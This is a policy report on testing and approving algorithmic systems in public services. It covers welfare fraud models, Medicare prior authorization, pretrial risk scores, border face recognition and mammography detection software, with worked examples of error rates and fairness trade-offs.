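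In August 2026 the IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, said it was assured, based on confidential information from the department, that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. This rules out only one cause of the disparity, because a model that doesn't use nationality can still flag one nationality more often if it relies on other facts that differ between the groups.

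The department also looked at how often caseworkers rejected the requests the model had referred. If they reject the same share in both groups, the flags are probably about equally accurate for both, and one group's higher referral rate may reflect more fraud in that group. But caseworkers who know a request was flagged may look harder for a reason to reject it, and the rejection rates also leave out requests the model didn't refer.

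The department could address both weaknesses by adding some randomly chosen, unflagged requests to the caseworkers' queue without marking them. If caseworkers rejected these nearly as often as the flagged ones, the model would be adding little. The test should be small because it would delay payment to some honest people, but flagged claimants already face that delay.

### What is known about Medicare's WISeR program

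In January 2026 CMS began WISeR, a six-year trial in six states. Private companies use AI and other technology to help decide whether Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, should pay for selected treatments. They do this either before treatment or before payment. RISE's *New report* lists skin substitutes, nerve stimulator implants and a type of knee surgery among the treatments covered.

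CMS sought "qualified technology partners", and CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes work with the companies to test whether their online portals were ready. A portal test can show that a doctor's request will arrive, but not whether the company will decide it correctly. To test those decisions, CMS could give every company the same set of past cases that independent clinicians had already decided, and count both the wrongful refusals and the wrongful approvals.

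Early results cover only part of the program. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first, and 84% after a physician reviewed the initial refusals. Physicians therefore reversed about 58% of the refusals (22 of every 38). Some of those requests may have lacked paperwork at first, so a reversed refusal was not necessarily a mistake by the company. The final rate also doesn't show how many of the remaining 16% met Medicare's rules.

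That number matters because CMS pays the companies a share of the savings (DLA Piper, 2026). CMS argues that this gives them no reason to refuse valid requests, and says it will monitor refusals and can cut a company's payments or remove it. But a wrongful refusal also reduces spending if nobody contests it. To catch these cases, CMS would have to check a random sample of all refusals, including uncontested ones.

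### Whether human review is enough

In Michigan, fraud findings with human involvement were wrong 44% of the time, against 85% for software alone. This gives some support to agencies, which often defend such systems by saying that a person reviews every flag. But the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. Staff used the same logic trees as MiDAS, so they were also instructed to find fraud if a claimant had not replied.

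An approver should also check that the review happens. In the Michigan lawsuit, an agency witness said that an examiner had made the fraud findings against a claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the case log marked each status change "batch", the label for automatic steps, and the changes came seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

A low rate of changes can mean that the software is good or that reviewers are not checking closely, so counting how often they overrule it is not enough. Charette cites a system for rating veterans' disabilities that awarded significantly more than human raters would have, yet staff changed only 2% of its 1.4 million ratings. The Texas physicians, by contrast, changed more than half of the refusals they reviewed. They had medical training and the authority to reach a different decision, though their patients still had to wait for it.

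In the example of 10,000 claimants, suppose reviewers confirm all 90 guilty people the system flagged and clear 90% of the 990 honest ones. The agency would still punish 99 honest people, more than the 90 guilty ones. If the reviewers cleared 99%, it would punish about 10. The approver therefore needs to know the reviewers' error rate as well as the software's, and can measure it by mixing closed cases with known answers into the reviewers' normal work. The reviewers also need enough time to review all 1,080 files. If the agency cannot give them that time, it should raise the system's cut-off so that fewer people are flagged.

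## Checking that a pretrial risk score works in the court that will use it

A pretrial risk score forecasts what a defendant will do if a judge releases them, so a court can check it only by comparing many forecasts with what later happened in its own cases. Several American courts first made this comparison years after their judges had started using the score.

### How the Public Safety Assessment works

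Hundreds of localities in at least 26 states use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The foundation now called Arnold Ventures developed it in 2013, according to APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021). The PSA is free, and staff can complete it from court records without interviewing anyone.

Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* describes how researchers built the assessment. They assembled 1,515,051 cases from seven states, the District of Columbia and the federal courts, covering about 300 jurisdictions, and kept the 746,525 in which the defendant was released before trial. They chose the nine of 960 possible risk factors that best predicted a missed court date, a new arrest and a new arrest for a violent crime. Eight of the nine concern the current charge or the defendant's record, and the other is age.

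Take an invented defendant, a 21-year-old whom police arrest for shoplifting while he awaits trial on an earlier charge. He has one misdemeanor conviction, missed one court date last year and has never served a sentence behind bars. Sacramento County's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2022) reprints the official weights, which give him these points:

| Fact | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
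|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 of 7 | 7 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
| Result | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 5 on a scale of 1 to 6 | No flag (a flag needs 4 points) |

Without the pending charge, on which no court has yet ruled, his new-arrest score would fall from 5 to 3.

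A locally written table then turns the two scores into a recommendation. In Multnomah County, Oregon, the highest scores lead to weekly phone calls and perhaps a monthly visit, according to *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026). Judges there do not use the scores to decide whether to jail someone. In San Francisco, high scores can produce the recommendation "Release Not Recommended", and some charges produce it whatever the score. Skog and Lacoe (2021) point out in *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* that such tables reflect how much risk local officials will tolerate. Validating the scores therefore does not support the recommendations, which an approver has to examine separately.

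### Why one score means different risks in different courts

The hypothetical defendant scored 4 for risk of missing court and 5 for risk of a new arrest. The table shows how often released people with those scores missed court or were arrested again in five sets of data. The national figures come from an Arnold Ventures validation that Skog and Lacoe cite.

| Data | Missed court, score 4 | New arrest, score 5 |
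|---|---|---|
| National validation | 31% | 48% |
| San Francisco | 60% | 68% |
| Pennington County, South Dakota | 36% | 49% |
| Two New Mexico districts | 37% | 34% |
| Multnomah County, Oregon | 35% | 30% |

The national figures would have led a San Francisco judge to expect about three in ten people with this missed-court score to miss a hearing, but six in ten did. Some of the variation comes from record-keeping, since Skog and Lacoe counted arrests anywhere in California, while Lovins and Magnuson counted new jail bookings. The places also differ in what police and prosecutors pursue, what help defendants get in returning to court, and how long cases last, because longer cases have more hearings to miss.

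The AUC does not show whether a given score corresponds to a different failure rate in the local court, because the ranking of defendants could stay the same even if everyone's risk doubled. An approver should therefore also ask for the local failure rate at each score and give it to the judges.

### The missing outcomes of people who stay in jail

Bail records show outcomes only for released defendants, so a validation has to leave out everyone who stayed in jail. Skog and Lacoe studied 9,881 released people and left out 3,530 detained ones. The detained people were more likely to have a flag for violence (31%, compared with 12% of those released).

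Among the released people, 49% missed at least one hearing. The data cannot show how many of the detained people would have missed one, so the rate for both groups together could be anywhere from 36%, if none of them would have, to 62%, if all of them would have.

The gap can also distort the results for a single score. Judges consider facts that the score leaves out, such as a relative's promise to drive the defendant to court. If they release the more reliable people among those with high scores, people with high scores will look less risky than they are. The extra supervision that people with high scores usually get has a similar effect. A court that assigns cases to judges at random can recover part of the missing information, because a lenient judge releases some people whom a stricter one would have jailed.

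Approvers should also check that the researchers removed the detained people from the data. In their New Mexico study, *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) say they excluded anyone who stayed in custody throughout, but their sample summary lists only 83% as released. Lovins and Magnuson give three rules for selecting cases, none of which requires release from jail. If jailed people remain in the data, they count as having attended court, so their high scores look like mistakes.

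### What an AUC of 0.65 means for a judge

An AUC of 0.65 means that, when one of two released people missed court and the other did not, the score had ranked the one who missed court as riskier about 65% of the time. Lovins and Magnuson report that many criminal justice tools have AUCs between 0.63 and 0.68 and that values above 0.70 are rare.

Verbal ratings of AUC are little help because the scales differ. An AUC of 0.65 is "good" on the scale used in Pennington County, "moderate" on Multnomah County's and "fair" on New Mexico's. The number of people affected is more informative.

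New Mexico's new-arrest score had an AUC of 0.68. Of the 10,872 cases in the study, 1,639 had a score of 5 or 6, and the defendant was arrested again in about 607 of those. If judges had jailed everyone with those scores, they would have held about 1,032 people who were not arrested again. They would also have released about 71% of the people who were, because far more people had lower scores.

The score still separates groups usefully. New arrests followed in 8% of cases with the lowest score and 40% of those with the highest. This makes the score a reasonable basis for deciding who gets a reminder call, since an unnecessary call does little harm, but a poor basis for detention, since most of the people held would not have been arrested again if released.

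The violence flag is weaker. In Multnomah County its AUC was 0.52, and 10% of flagged people had a new violent arrest, compared with 6% of people who weren't flagged. The county had anticipated this, so it kept the flag out of the reports that judges see but calculated it from the start so that researchers could test it. Other approvers could do the same for any output they doubt.

### What courts knew at adoption and what they learned later

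All four places in the next table began with a score built mostly on cases from elsewhere. None of the seven state datasets used to build the PSA came from California, New Mexico, South Dakota or Oregon, although the federal data covered the whole country.

| Place | Adopted | Local study | Cases used | AUC, missed court | AUC, new arrest | Results by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | May 2016 | 2021 | 9,881 of 13,411 | 0.63 | 0.62 | At equal scores, missed-court rates differed by race but new-arrest rates did not |
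| New Mexico | June 2017 in Bernalillo County, elsewhere from February 2020 | December 2025 | 10,872 of 53,268 | 0.71 | 0.68 | Not tested, because race was missing for 65% |
| Pennington County | 2018 | January 2025 | 4,570 of 20,326 | 0.55 | 0.63 | Missed court: 0.48 Native American, 0.64 white. New arrest: 0.61 and 0.65 |
| Multnomah County | June 2023 | January 2026 | 7,077 of 34,920 | 0.63 | 0.66 | Missed court: 0.63 white, 0.61 Black, 0.64 Hispanic. New arrest: 0.65, 0.63 and 0.68 |

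San Francisco had the best evidence before adopting the score. A researcher applied it to local cases from 2010 to 2013 and found that it predicted all three outcomes adequately, but did not check whether it worked equally well for different races. The test also underestimated risk. Among people with the lowest missed-court score, 84% attended every hearing in the test data, compared with 66% once the score was in use. The test used only San Francisco records, so it missed convictions and arrests elsewhere. It was still worth doing, but a court that repeats it should use statewide records.

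Multnomah County replaced an older tool that required an interview because staff could not interview enough people before their first hearing. That was a good practical reason to switch, but it did not show that the new score was accurate. The county got a local study within three years, which found that the score predicted less well for felonies, with AUCs of 0.59 for both missed court dates and new arrests. Judges should therefore rely on it less in felony cases.

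New Mexico tried the score in one county first, which could have been a sound way to stage deployment. Severson and colleagues say the statewide expansion followed studies showing that the tool worked there, but by their own dates the expansion began in February 2020 and the first of those studies appeared in 2021. That study found AUCs of 0.64 for both missed court dates and new arrests, and no significant difference by race.

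In the rest of the state, the researchers could use data from only two of six districts. Daily jail release logs were missing for at least 40% of cases, and many of the remaining logs were handwritten or badly scanned. The state could have required every district to record race and release dates before it began using the score. Without those records, nobody can check whether the score works for Native American or Hispanic defendants in most of New Mexico.

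### The score that failed in Pennington County

Pennington County adopted the PSA partly to reduce the number of Native Americans in its jail, who make up about 10% of the county's population but 50% of the people in jail. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, found that the PSA's score for predicting missed court hearings ranked Native American defendants by risk slightly worse than chance. Only 43% of Native American defendants with the lowest score attended every hearing, compared with 60% of those with the highest. The score worked as intended for white defendants, whose attendance fell from 84% at the lowest score to 53% at the highest.

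The county's records may explain part of this. Staff could enter only whichever came first, a missed hearing or a new arrest, so a person who was rearrested before missing a hearing was recorded as having attended. The same rule casts doubt on one of the study's main findings, that about two-thirds of people attended court and avoided arrest. The study reports 1,700 cases with a missed date and 1,697 with a new arrest. If no case could have both, as the study says, 74% had one or the other and only about a quarter had neither.

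The sample was also narrow. The researchers had to drop 8,320 open cases. They also dropped 2,956 cases in which a judge had set bail, because the data did not show whether the person had paid it and been released. A broader sample might give a better result, but the difference between the two groups is too large to ignore. Zottola and colleagues advised the county to stop using the missed-court score to set release conditions.

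The county could have found this out before 2018 by scoring 500 closed cases of released Native American defendants. The margin of error on the AUC would have been about 0.05 either way, small enough to distinguish 0.48 from 0.64. There was also little evidence from elsewhere. Zottola and colleagues list 12 earlier PSA validations, none from South Dakota, and 11 of them date from 2020 or later.

### How California required validation

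The California Legislature's *SB36* (2019) requires agencies to validate tools already in use, measuring accuracy and any bias by gender, race or ethnicity. The act originally set a deadline of January 1, 2021, but courts eventually worked to a date six months later. An agency without recent data may use data from a similar place in California, so a county can comply without testing the tool on its own defendants.

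The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2021) started with 134,253 assessed bookings from the state's pilot projects, but only 23,353 involved a person who was released from jail and whose case had ended. One tool had too few cases for any validation, and two others, including the Ohio tool, had too few for a test by race. The Ohio tool's original validation used 452 cases, according to a survey by the think tank R Street (2023).

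The Judicial Council of California's *SB 36* (2024) reports that, five years after the law passed, only the 17 pilot courts had the data systems needed to meet the law's separate reporting duties. Still, the law led to the San Francisco study and a repeat validation in Sacramento, both of which included tests by race. Requiring validation before adoption would have been better, but even a later deadline was an improvement on letting each court choose the date.

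### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

The best-known dispute about race and risk scores concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool made by the company Northpointe, now Equivant. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis by Angwin, Larson and colleagues of scores in Broward County, Florida. They compared the scores with new criminal charges over the next two years. These are the results, with medium and high scores counted as "higher risk":

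| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Charged with a new crime | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not charged again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated lower risk, among those charged again | 28% | 48% |
| Charged again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the second and third rows. Among people who faced no new charges, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Northpointe replied that the fourth row was the right test because a judge needs a rating to mean the same thing for everyone. In both groups, about six in ten people rated higher risk faced new charges.

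Both descriptions are correct. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Chouldechova showed that an imperfect score cannot be fair in both ways if the groups reoffend at different rates. The three accuracy measures are tied together by arithmetic:

false alarm rate = sensitivity × (1 − PPV) / PPV × p / (1 − p)

Suppose a score has the same sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) in two groups of 1,000 people. In each group it flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The score flags 300 of them and 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false alarm rate of 40%. In the second group, 200 people reoffend. The score flags 120 of them and 80 of the 800 who do not, a false alarm rate of 10%. Because the groups reoffend at different rates, equalizing the false alarm rates would make the sensitivity or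 the PPV unequal.

An approver has to choose, because more data or a better vendor will not remove this conflict. If a flag leads to jail, false alarms are the most damaging errors, and there is a good case for limiting them in every group. If it leads to a reminder call, a rating that indicates the same risk in every group is probably more useful.

The rates also need scrutiny. In Sacramento, 37% of released people were arrested again, but only 16% had a new arrest that led to charges and 12% had one that led to a conviction. The court records behind the last two figures are incomplete. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overstate how much crime that group commits.

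A risk score can have the same AUC for each race even when its false alarm rates, or the failure rates at a given score, differ by race. In Sacramento, the AUCs did not differ significantly by race, but at the same score, Black defendants were less likely than white defendants to miss court and more likely to have a new violent arrest. A court should ask for each group's false alarm rate and its failure rate at each score.

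### What Loomis required of courts

Two months after ProPublica's article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State v. Loomis*. A judge had referred to a COMPAS score when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated due process, partly because Northpointe kept its formula secret and he could not challenge it.

The court allowed the use of COMPAS but set limits. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. The report that contains the score must also warn the judge that:

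- the company does not disclose how it calculates the score;
- no study had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin;
- some studies suggest that it may rate minority offenders as higher risk too often;
- users must keep monitoring the tool and adjusting it as populations change;
- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

In the second warning, the court conceded that the state was using a tool without local validation. It could have barred the score until someone did the validation study, but it left the judge to allow for the uncertainty. A judge can hardly do that, because a judge who knows only that a score is untested can't tell whether it is too high or too low. SB 36 is stronger on this point because it requires the validation study. The PSA avoids the objection about secrecy because anyone can recalculate a score from the published weights.

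### Whether unaided judges would do better

Defenders of risk scores say critics compare the scores with perfection instead of the actual alternative, a judge with a few minutes and a case file. Severson and colleagues argue that judges face the same uncertainty and have their own biases. Lovins and Magnuson add that judges in the same court weigh the same facts differently, so similar defendants get different treatment. They cite research finding that tools predict better than professional judgment alone.

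Comparing the score with an unaided judge is right, and it is a good reason not to reject a score merely because its AUC is 0.65, since the judge may do worse. But Lovins and Magnuson support their claim that the tools have an advantage by citing a review of predictions of violent, sexual and other offending, not of missed court dates. None of the four local studies measured how accurately the judges predicted. Even if the tools were generally more accurate than judges, that would not help Native American defendants in Pennington County, for whom the missed-court score did about as well as random guessing. A faulty score also affects cases in every courtroom that uses it, not just one judge's cases.

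A court could make the comparison itself before adopting the score. For a few months, judges would write down how likely each defendant was to miss court, while staff calculated scores without showing them to the judges. Once the cases closed, the court could check both sets of predictions against whether the released defendants came to court. That would show whether the judges or the score predicted better, but not whether judges make better decisions when they see the score. Researchers have tried to measure that in Dane County, Wisconsin, and in Kentucky.

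## Testing border systems under the conditions in which they run

Courts can eventually compare pretrial scores with what released defendants did, but border agencies can rarely check for errors this way, because a traveler who passes a gate on someone else's passport leaves no record of the error. The agencies have to test with people whose identities they already know, and such a test is informative only if its conditions resemble those in which the system will run.

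### Checking one passport and searching a watchlist

Face recognition software calculates how similar two photos are and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold. The system's owner sets that threshold, according to a presentation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches between different people but more misses, in which the software fails to match two photos of the same person.

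A passport gate uses one-to-one matching, comparing the traveler's face with the passport photo. A watchlist camera uses one-to-many matching, comparing the face with every photo on a list. Suppose an airport handles 100,000 travelers a day, its watchlist has 10,000 names, and the software wrongly matches one in every million pairs of different people.

| | Passport gate | Watchlist camera |
|---|---|---|
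| Comparisons per traveler | 1 | 10,000 |
| Comparisons per day | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| False matches per day | 0.1 at most | About 1,000 |

The figure for the gate is a maximum because a false match there requires an impostor. The gates would admit one impostor every ten days only if every traveler carried someone else's passport. If ten people on the watchlist pass through in a day and the software recognizes them all, only about 1% of that day's alarms are correct. To reduce false alarms to ten a day, the airport would need a false match rate of one in 100 million, and at that threshold the software would miss more of the listed people. False alarms also increase with the size of the watchlist, so an agency that doubles its list should test again.

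Most of the trouble at passport gates comes from misses, in which the system fails to match two photos of the same person. The trade publication Biometric Update reported on NIST's March 2026 results for more than 350 algorithms. The algorithm ranked 112th at comparing pairs of border photos missed 1.08% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million. At an airport with 100,000 honest travelers a day, it would send about 1,080 of them to an officer.

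### What NIST's tests measure

Developers voluntarily submit software to NIST, which runs it on large collections of stored photos. For one-to-many matching, an approver should look for the share of searches that wrongly return a match, because this figure reflects the size of the database. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people at a setting that allowed one false match in 1,000 searches for people who were not in the database. With 100,000 travelers a day, that setting would still produce about 100 false alarms daily.

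The best results keep improving. The French company Idemia says it came first in most of NIST's one-to-many tests in August 2026. The largest test involved 12 million identities. Idemia's errors were more than 40% lower than in 2025, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026).

Some published figures describe a different task, called investigation mode, in which the software lists its best candidates and a person makes the decision. Biometric Update reported that ROC's software, searching 1.6 million faces in this mode, missed just under 0.001% of travelers. The correct figure is probably 0.1%, since NIST usually gives such rates as proportions. An airport cannot use either figure to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

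NIST has also simulated aircraft boarding, where some airlines match faces instead of checking boarding passes and US authorities use the matches to record departures. For a 2021 report, it tested 29 algorithms on 567 simulated flights with 420 passengers each. NIST reports that the seven best algorithms recognized at least 99.5% of passengers at the first attempt from a single stored photo. An error rate of 0.5% would leave about two passengers per flight for staff to check by hand. The most accurate algorithm recognized everyone on 428 flights and missed at least one passenger on each of the other 139.

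### What laboratory photos leave out

These were NIST's "offline simulations", so every passenger already had a photo. At a real gate, the camera may fail, the network may be slow, or staff may wave people through so a late flight can leave. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2018 that a pilot of face matching for departing passengers had confirmed the identities of only 85% of them, and blamed poor networks, too few staff and rushed boarding. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the departure system had exceeded its accuracy goals but missed its goal of photographing 97% of travelers, because airlines did not photograph everyone. An approver should ask what share of all travelers the system processed correctly, including those it never photographed.

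Photo quality matters too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that accuracy is high when people cooperate with the camera, but that false matches had been linked to at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. These cases involved police searches, so they don't provide an error rate for airport gates, but they show how much can go wrong when an officer trusts a match from a poor image.

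### The lie detector whose error rate stayed secret

Between 2016 and 2019 the European Union spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project that included a lie detector for travelers. According to Patrick Breyer's *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research*, people would answer questions at home in front of a webcam before their trip, and software would judge from their facial expressions whether they were lying. Biometric Update reports that the project tested the software in a pilot but did not use it to refuse anyone entry.

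In 2018, O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, who worked on the detector, described an early experiment. About 30 volunteers packed a suitcase and answered questions from a computer-generated border guard, some truthfully and others acting out a lie. The software was right about three times in four. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be from below 60% to above 85%. Acting out a lie about a suitcase also differs from lying to a real border guard, and a nervous but honest traveler may look much like a liar.

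Even if the software correctly classified 75% of liars and 75% of honest people, it would be useless for screening. Suppose one traveler in 1,000 lies. Among 100,000 travelers, the software would flag 75 of the 100 liars and 24,975 honest people, or 333 honest travelers for every liar flagged.

Breyer, a German civil liberties campaigner who later became a member of the European Parliament, asked for the project's results, ethics report and legal assessment. The Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) reported that the EU's Research Executive Agency refused, saying that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of the companies and institutes involved. Breyer sued in March 2019.

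In December 2021 the EU's General Court ordered partial disclosure. According to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, the claimant's account, the public could see passages about the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general, but the agency could withhold information about iBorderCtrl's own technology, including its false positives, the risk of discrimination and the measures to reduce it. Breyer appealed and lost in 2023, as Biometric Update reported. The released documents would therefore have given an agency considering a similar product the general debate about lie detection, but not the figures it needed most.

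### How nationality entered the UK visa tool

For years the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications. It put each one in a green, yellow or red stream, and red applications got the closest examination, according to Statewatch, a civil liberties group. Nationality was one of the factors used in the sorting. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, challenged the tool in court with the legal group Foxglove.

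JCWI argued that using nationality in this way was unlawful race discrimination. According to Monckton Chambers (2020), whose barristers represented the charity, JCWI also argued that the tool created a feedback loop in which officers refused more applicants of "suspect" nationalities, and those refusals then justified keeping the nationalities on the suspect list.

That could happen even if applicants from different countries posed the same risk. Suppose that 10% of applicants from each of two countries should be refused. Officers closely examine applications from the first country, which are rated red, so they refuse all of that 10% and wrongly refuse another 5%. They skim applications from the second country, which are rated green, and refuse only half of those they should. The refusal rates are 15% and 5%, so next year's statistics seem to confirm that the first country is three times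 as risky. The Home Office could have checked for this by removing the colors from a random sample of applications and having officers examine them all equally closely.

No public record shows that it did so. On August 3, 2020, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool "pending a redesign", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). The Home Office suspended the tool four days later. The BBC reported that the Home Office rejected Foxglove's description of the tool as "speedy boarding for white people" and said it had already been reviewing how the tool worked. Because the Home Office withdrew before a hearing, no court decided whether the tool was unlawful.

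Computer Weekly (2020) reported that the Home Office planned equality and data protection assessments for the process that would replace the tool. If the department had published such assessments before launching the original tool, critics could have raised the feedback loop at the start.

### What US officials assessed before using Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use to identify people they meet in the field and check their immigration status. It sends face images, fingerprints and photos of identity documents to matching systems run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP). ICE began using the app on May 20, 2025. The government first named NEC as the supplier of the app's face recognition technology in January 2026, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*.

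The known assessment from before the launch of ICE's facial recognition app is a privacy threshold analysis dated May 12, 2025, a short review of whether the app needed a full privacy impact assessment. It concluded that the app did, but privacy officers decided that existing documents were sufficient. The privacy group EPIC (2025) and other organizations objected that one of these documents covered people under investigation or facing removal. Officers, however, can point the app at anyone. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports that nobody may refuse a scan and that the government keeps the photos for 15 years, even those of US citizens.

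Eight months after launch, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed the app as high-impact in its public inventory of AI uses. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) found that ICE had not finished its impact assessment or its plans for monitoring harm. ICE also had no adequate fail-safe and no way for people to appeal. Memorandum M-25-21 gave ICE until April 2026 to finish, but ICE was already using the app on real people.

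In a June 12 update, DHS said that monitoring was now sufficient but gave no results or error rate. It also said that ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). CBP may have tested them, but airport tests would not show how well they work on the street. At boarding, each passenger looks into a fixed camera, and the software can search a few hundred photos of people expected on that flight. Bloomberg Law's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* reports that Mobile Fortify draws on a database of 1.2 billion images. Searching all of them at a false match rate of one in a million would produce about 1,200 false matches per scan. The app must therefore use a far stricter threshold or search only part of the database, and DHS has not published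 enough to show how well either works.

How officers treat a match may matter as much as its accuracy. CBP and the Transportation Security Administration check the person's identity documents when a match is in doubt. EPIC and its cosigners, citing news reports, wrote that ICE officers can apparently treat a match as conclusive even when other evidence contradicts it. A 2023 DHS directive prohibited using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement, and the groups asked whether it was still in force.

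Before launch, ICE could have recruited volunteers, some with photos in the database and some without, and had officers scan them outdoors at different times of day. A few thousand scans would have been enough to show whether false matches occurred in one scan in 100 or one in 1,000. Such a test is now more urgent. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE plans to give a face recognition app for checking immigration status to potentially more than a thousand other agencies.

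### What the EU required of its entry systems

The EU set legal conditions for its own large border systems. The Entry/Exit System replaces passport stamps for short-stay visitors from outside the EU with an electronic record that includes their fingerprints and a face image. Under the 2017 regulation that created it, the European Commission could set a start date only after the agency that runs the EU's large databases had completed a full test with the member states and each state had confirmed that its equipment and legal arrangements were ready.

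These conditions delayed the launch. In 2024, Biometric Update still gave October as the expected start date. The date slipped to November, and the Commission then called off the launch because France, Germany and the Netherlands had not confirmed that they were ready. The system began operating in stages in October 2025. Requiring each state's confirmation prevented a launch with three of the largest countries unprepared, though readiness is a lower standard than accuracy.

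ETIAS, the EU's travel authorization for visitors who don't need a visa, raises the same problem as the British visa tool. Its screening rules compare each application with risk indicators that can combine nationality, age range, sex, place of residence, education and occupation. The 2018 regulation requires officials to assess each indicator before and after use and to consult a screening board. Indicators may not rest on age or sex alone, or reveal characteristics such as race or religion. An application that matches an indicator goes to an officer, who may not refuse it automatically for that reason.

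Reviewers should also check which kind of statistic supports each indicator. Officials may use both overstay statistics and rates of refused authorizations, and the refusal rates could create the loop that JCWI described. Overstay figures are safer because the Entry/Exit System records when visitors leave, whether or not an officer was suspicious of them.

### Whether secrecy is justified

One of the two main reasons governments give for withholding evidence about border systems is that publication would harm the companies that make them. This is a fair reason to protect source code, but a weak one for hiding error rates. NIST publishes results for named products, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026) issued a press release about its own results. A company that refuses to disclose a false positive rate may be doing so because the rate is high.

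The argument is narrower in the iBorderCtrl case because the product was only a prototype. *EU*, an account by the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, reports that the General Court suggested democratic oversight should begin after such research ends. Early publicity can kill a useful idea, but the project ended in 2019 and the courts still allowed the agency to withhold the results for this technology.

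The other reason is that smugglers and people on watchlists could use the information to avoid detection. This justifies keeping the names on a watchlist secret, and perhaps the match threshold and the conditions in which a camera fails, but not hiding how many innocent people the system stops, how many people took part in the test or when it took place. An independent auditor can read the sensitive parts in confidence, provided the government says who the auditor was and what they saw.

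DHS told The Washington Post that Mobile Fortify was subject to "formal privacy oversight" and strict limits on data, according to Vanderbilt Law School. Outsiders can't judge that assurance without the test results. GAO found in February 2026 that the department's inventory contained the required information, but it did not review whether the systems worked. Records released in a lawsuit show that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23, according to Lawfare. In the July 2026 update, CBP reclassified a mobile identity tool for travelers as not high-impact and deleted the safeguards it had reported, without giving a reason, FedScoop found. Restoring those entries would let auditors ask for the tests behind them while revealing very little to smugglers.

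## Measuring what people do with the output

Even complete error rates describe only the software's output. The officers, doctors or judges who receive it may ignore it, trust it too much, or do the rest of their work differently because they have it. Large studies of breast screening and pretrial scores have compared decisions made with and without such software.

### How detection software spread in breast screening

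Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for the radiologist to look at again. In June 1998 the FDA granted premarket approval, its route for high-risk devices, to the first such product, R2 Technology's ImageChecker.

The supporting research, which Warren Burhenne and colleagues published in 2000, relied mostly on old images. They collected earlier mammograms of 427 women in whom a later screening found cancer. Panels of radiologists judged that 115 of the women should have been called back the first time, and the software marked the cancer in 89 of those cases (77%). The researchers also found that 14 radiologists did not call back more women once they had the software. They did not measure whether radiologists who saw the marks found more cancers.

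A later experiment shows how hard the marks can be to use. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom had a cancer that screening had missed. The software marked an average of 2.8 spots per woman. It marked the cancer in only 16 of the 31 cases, but marked at least one spot in 82% of the women without cancer. With its help, radiologists identified 42% of the cancers instead of 32%, and called back 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%. If 5 women in 1,000 had cancer and the rates changed by the same amounts, radiologists would call back about 140 more healthy women for each extra cancer they found, although the cancers in this study were unusually hard to see.

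A radiologist who learns that nearly all of the software's marks are false may stop taking them seriously. Another may come to rely on them and pass over a suspicious spot because the software didn't mark it.

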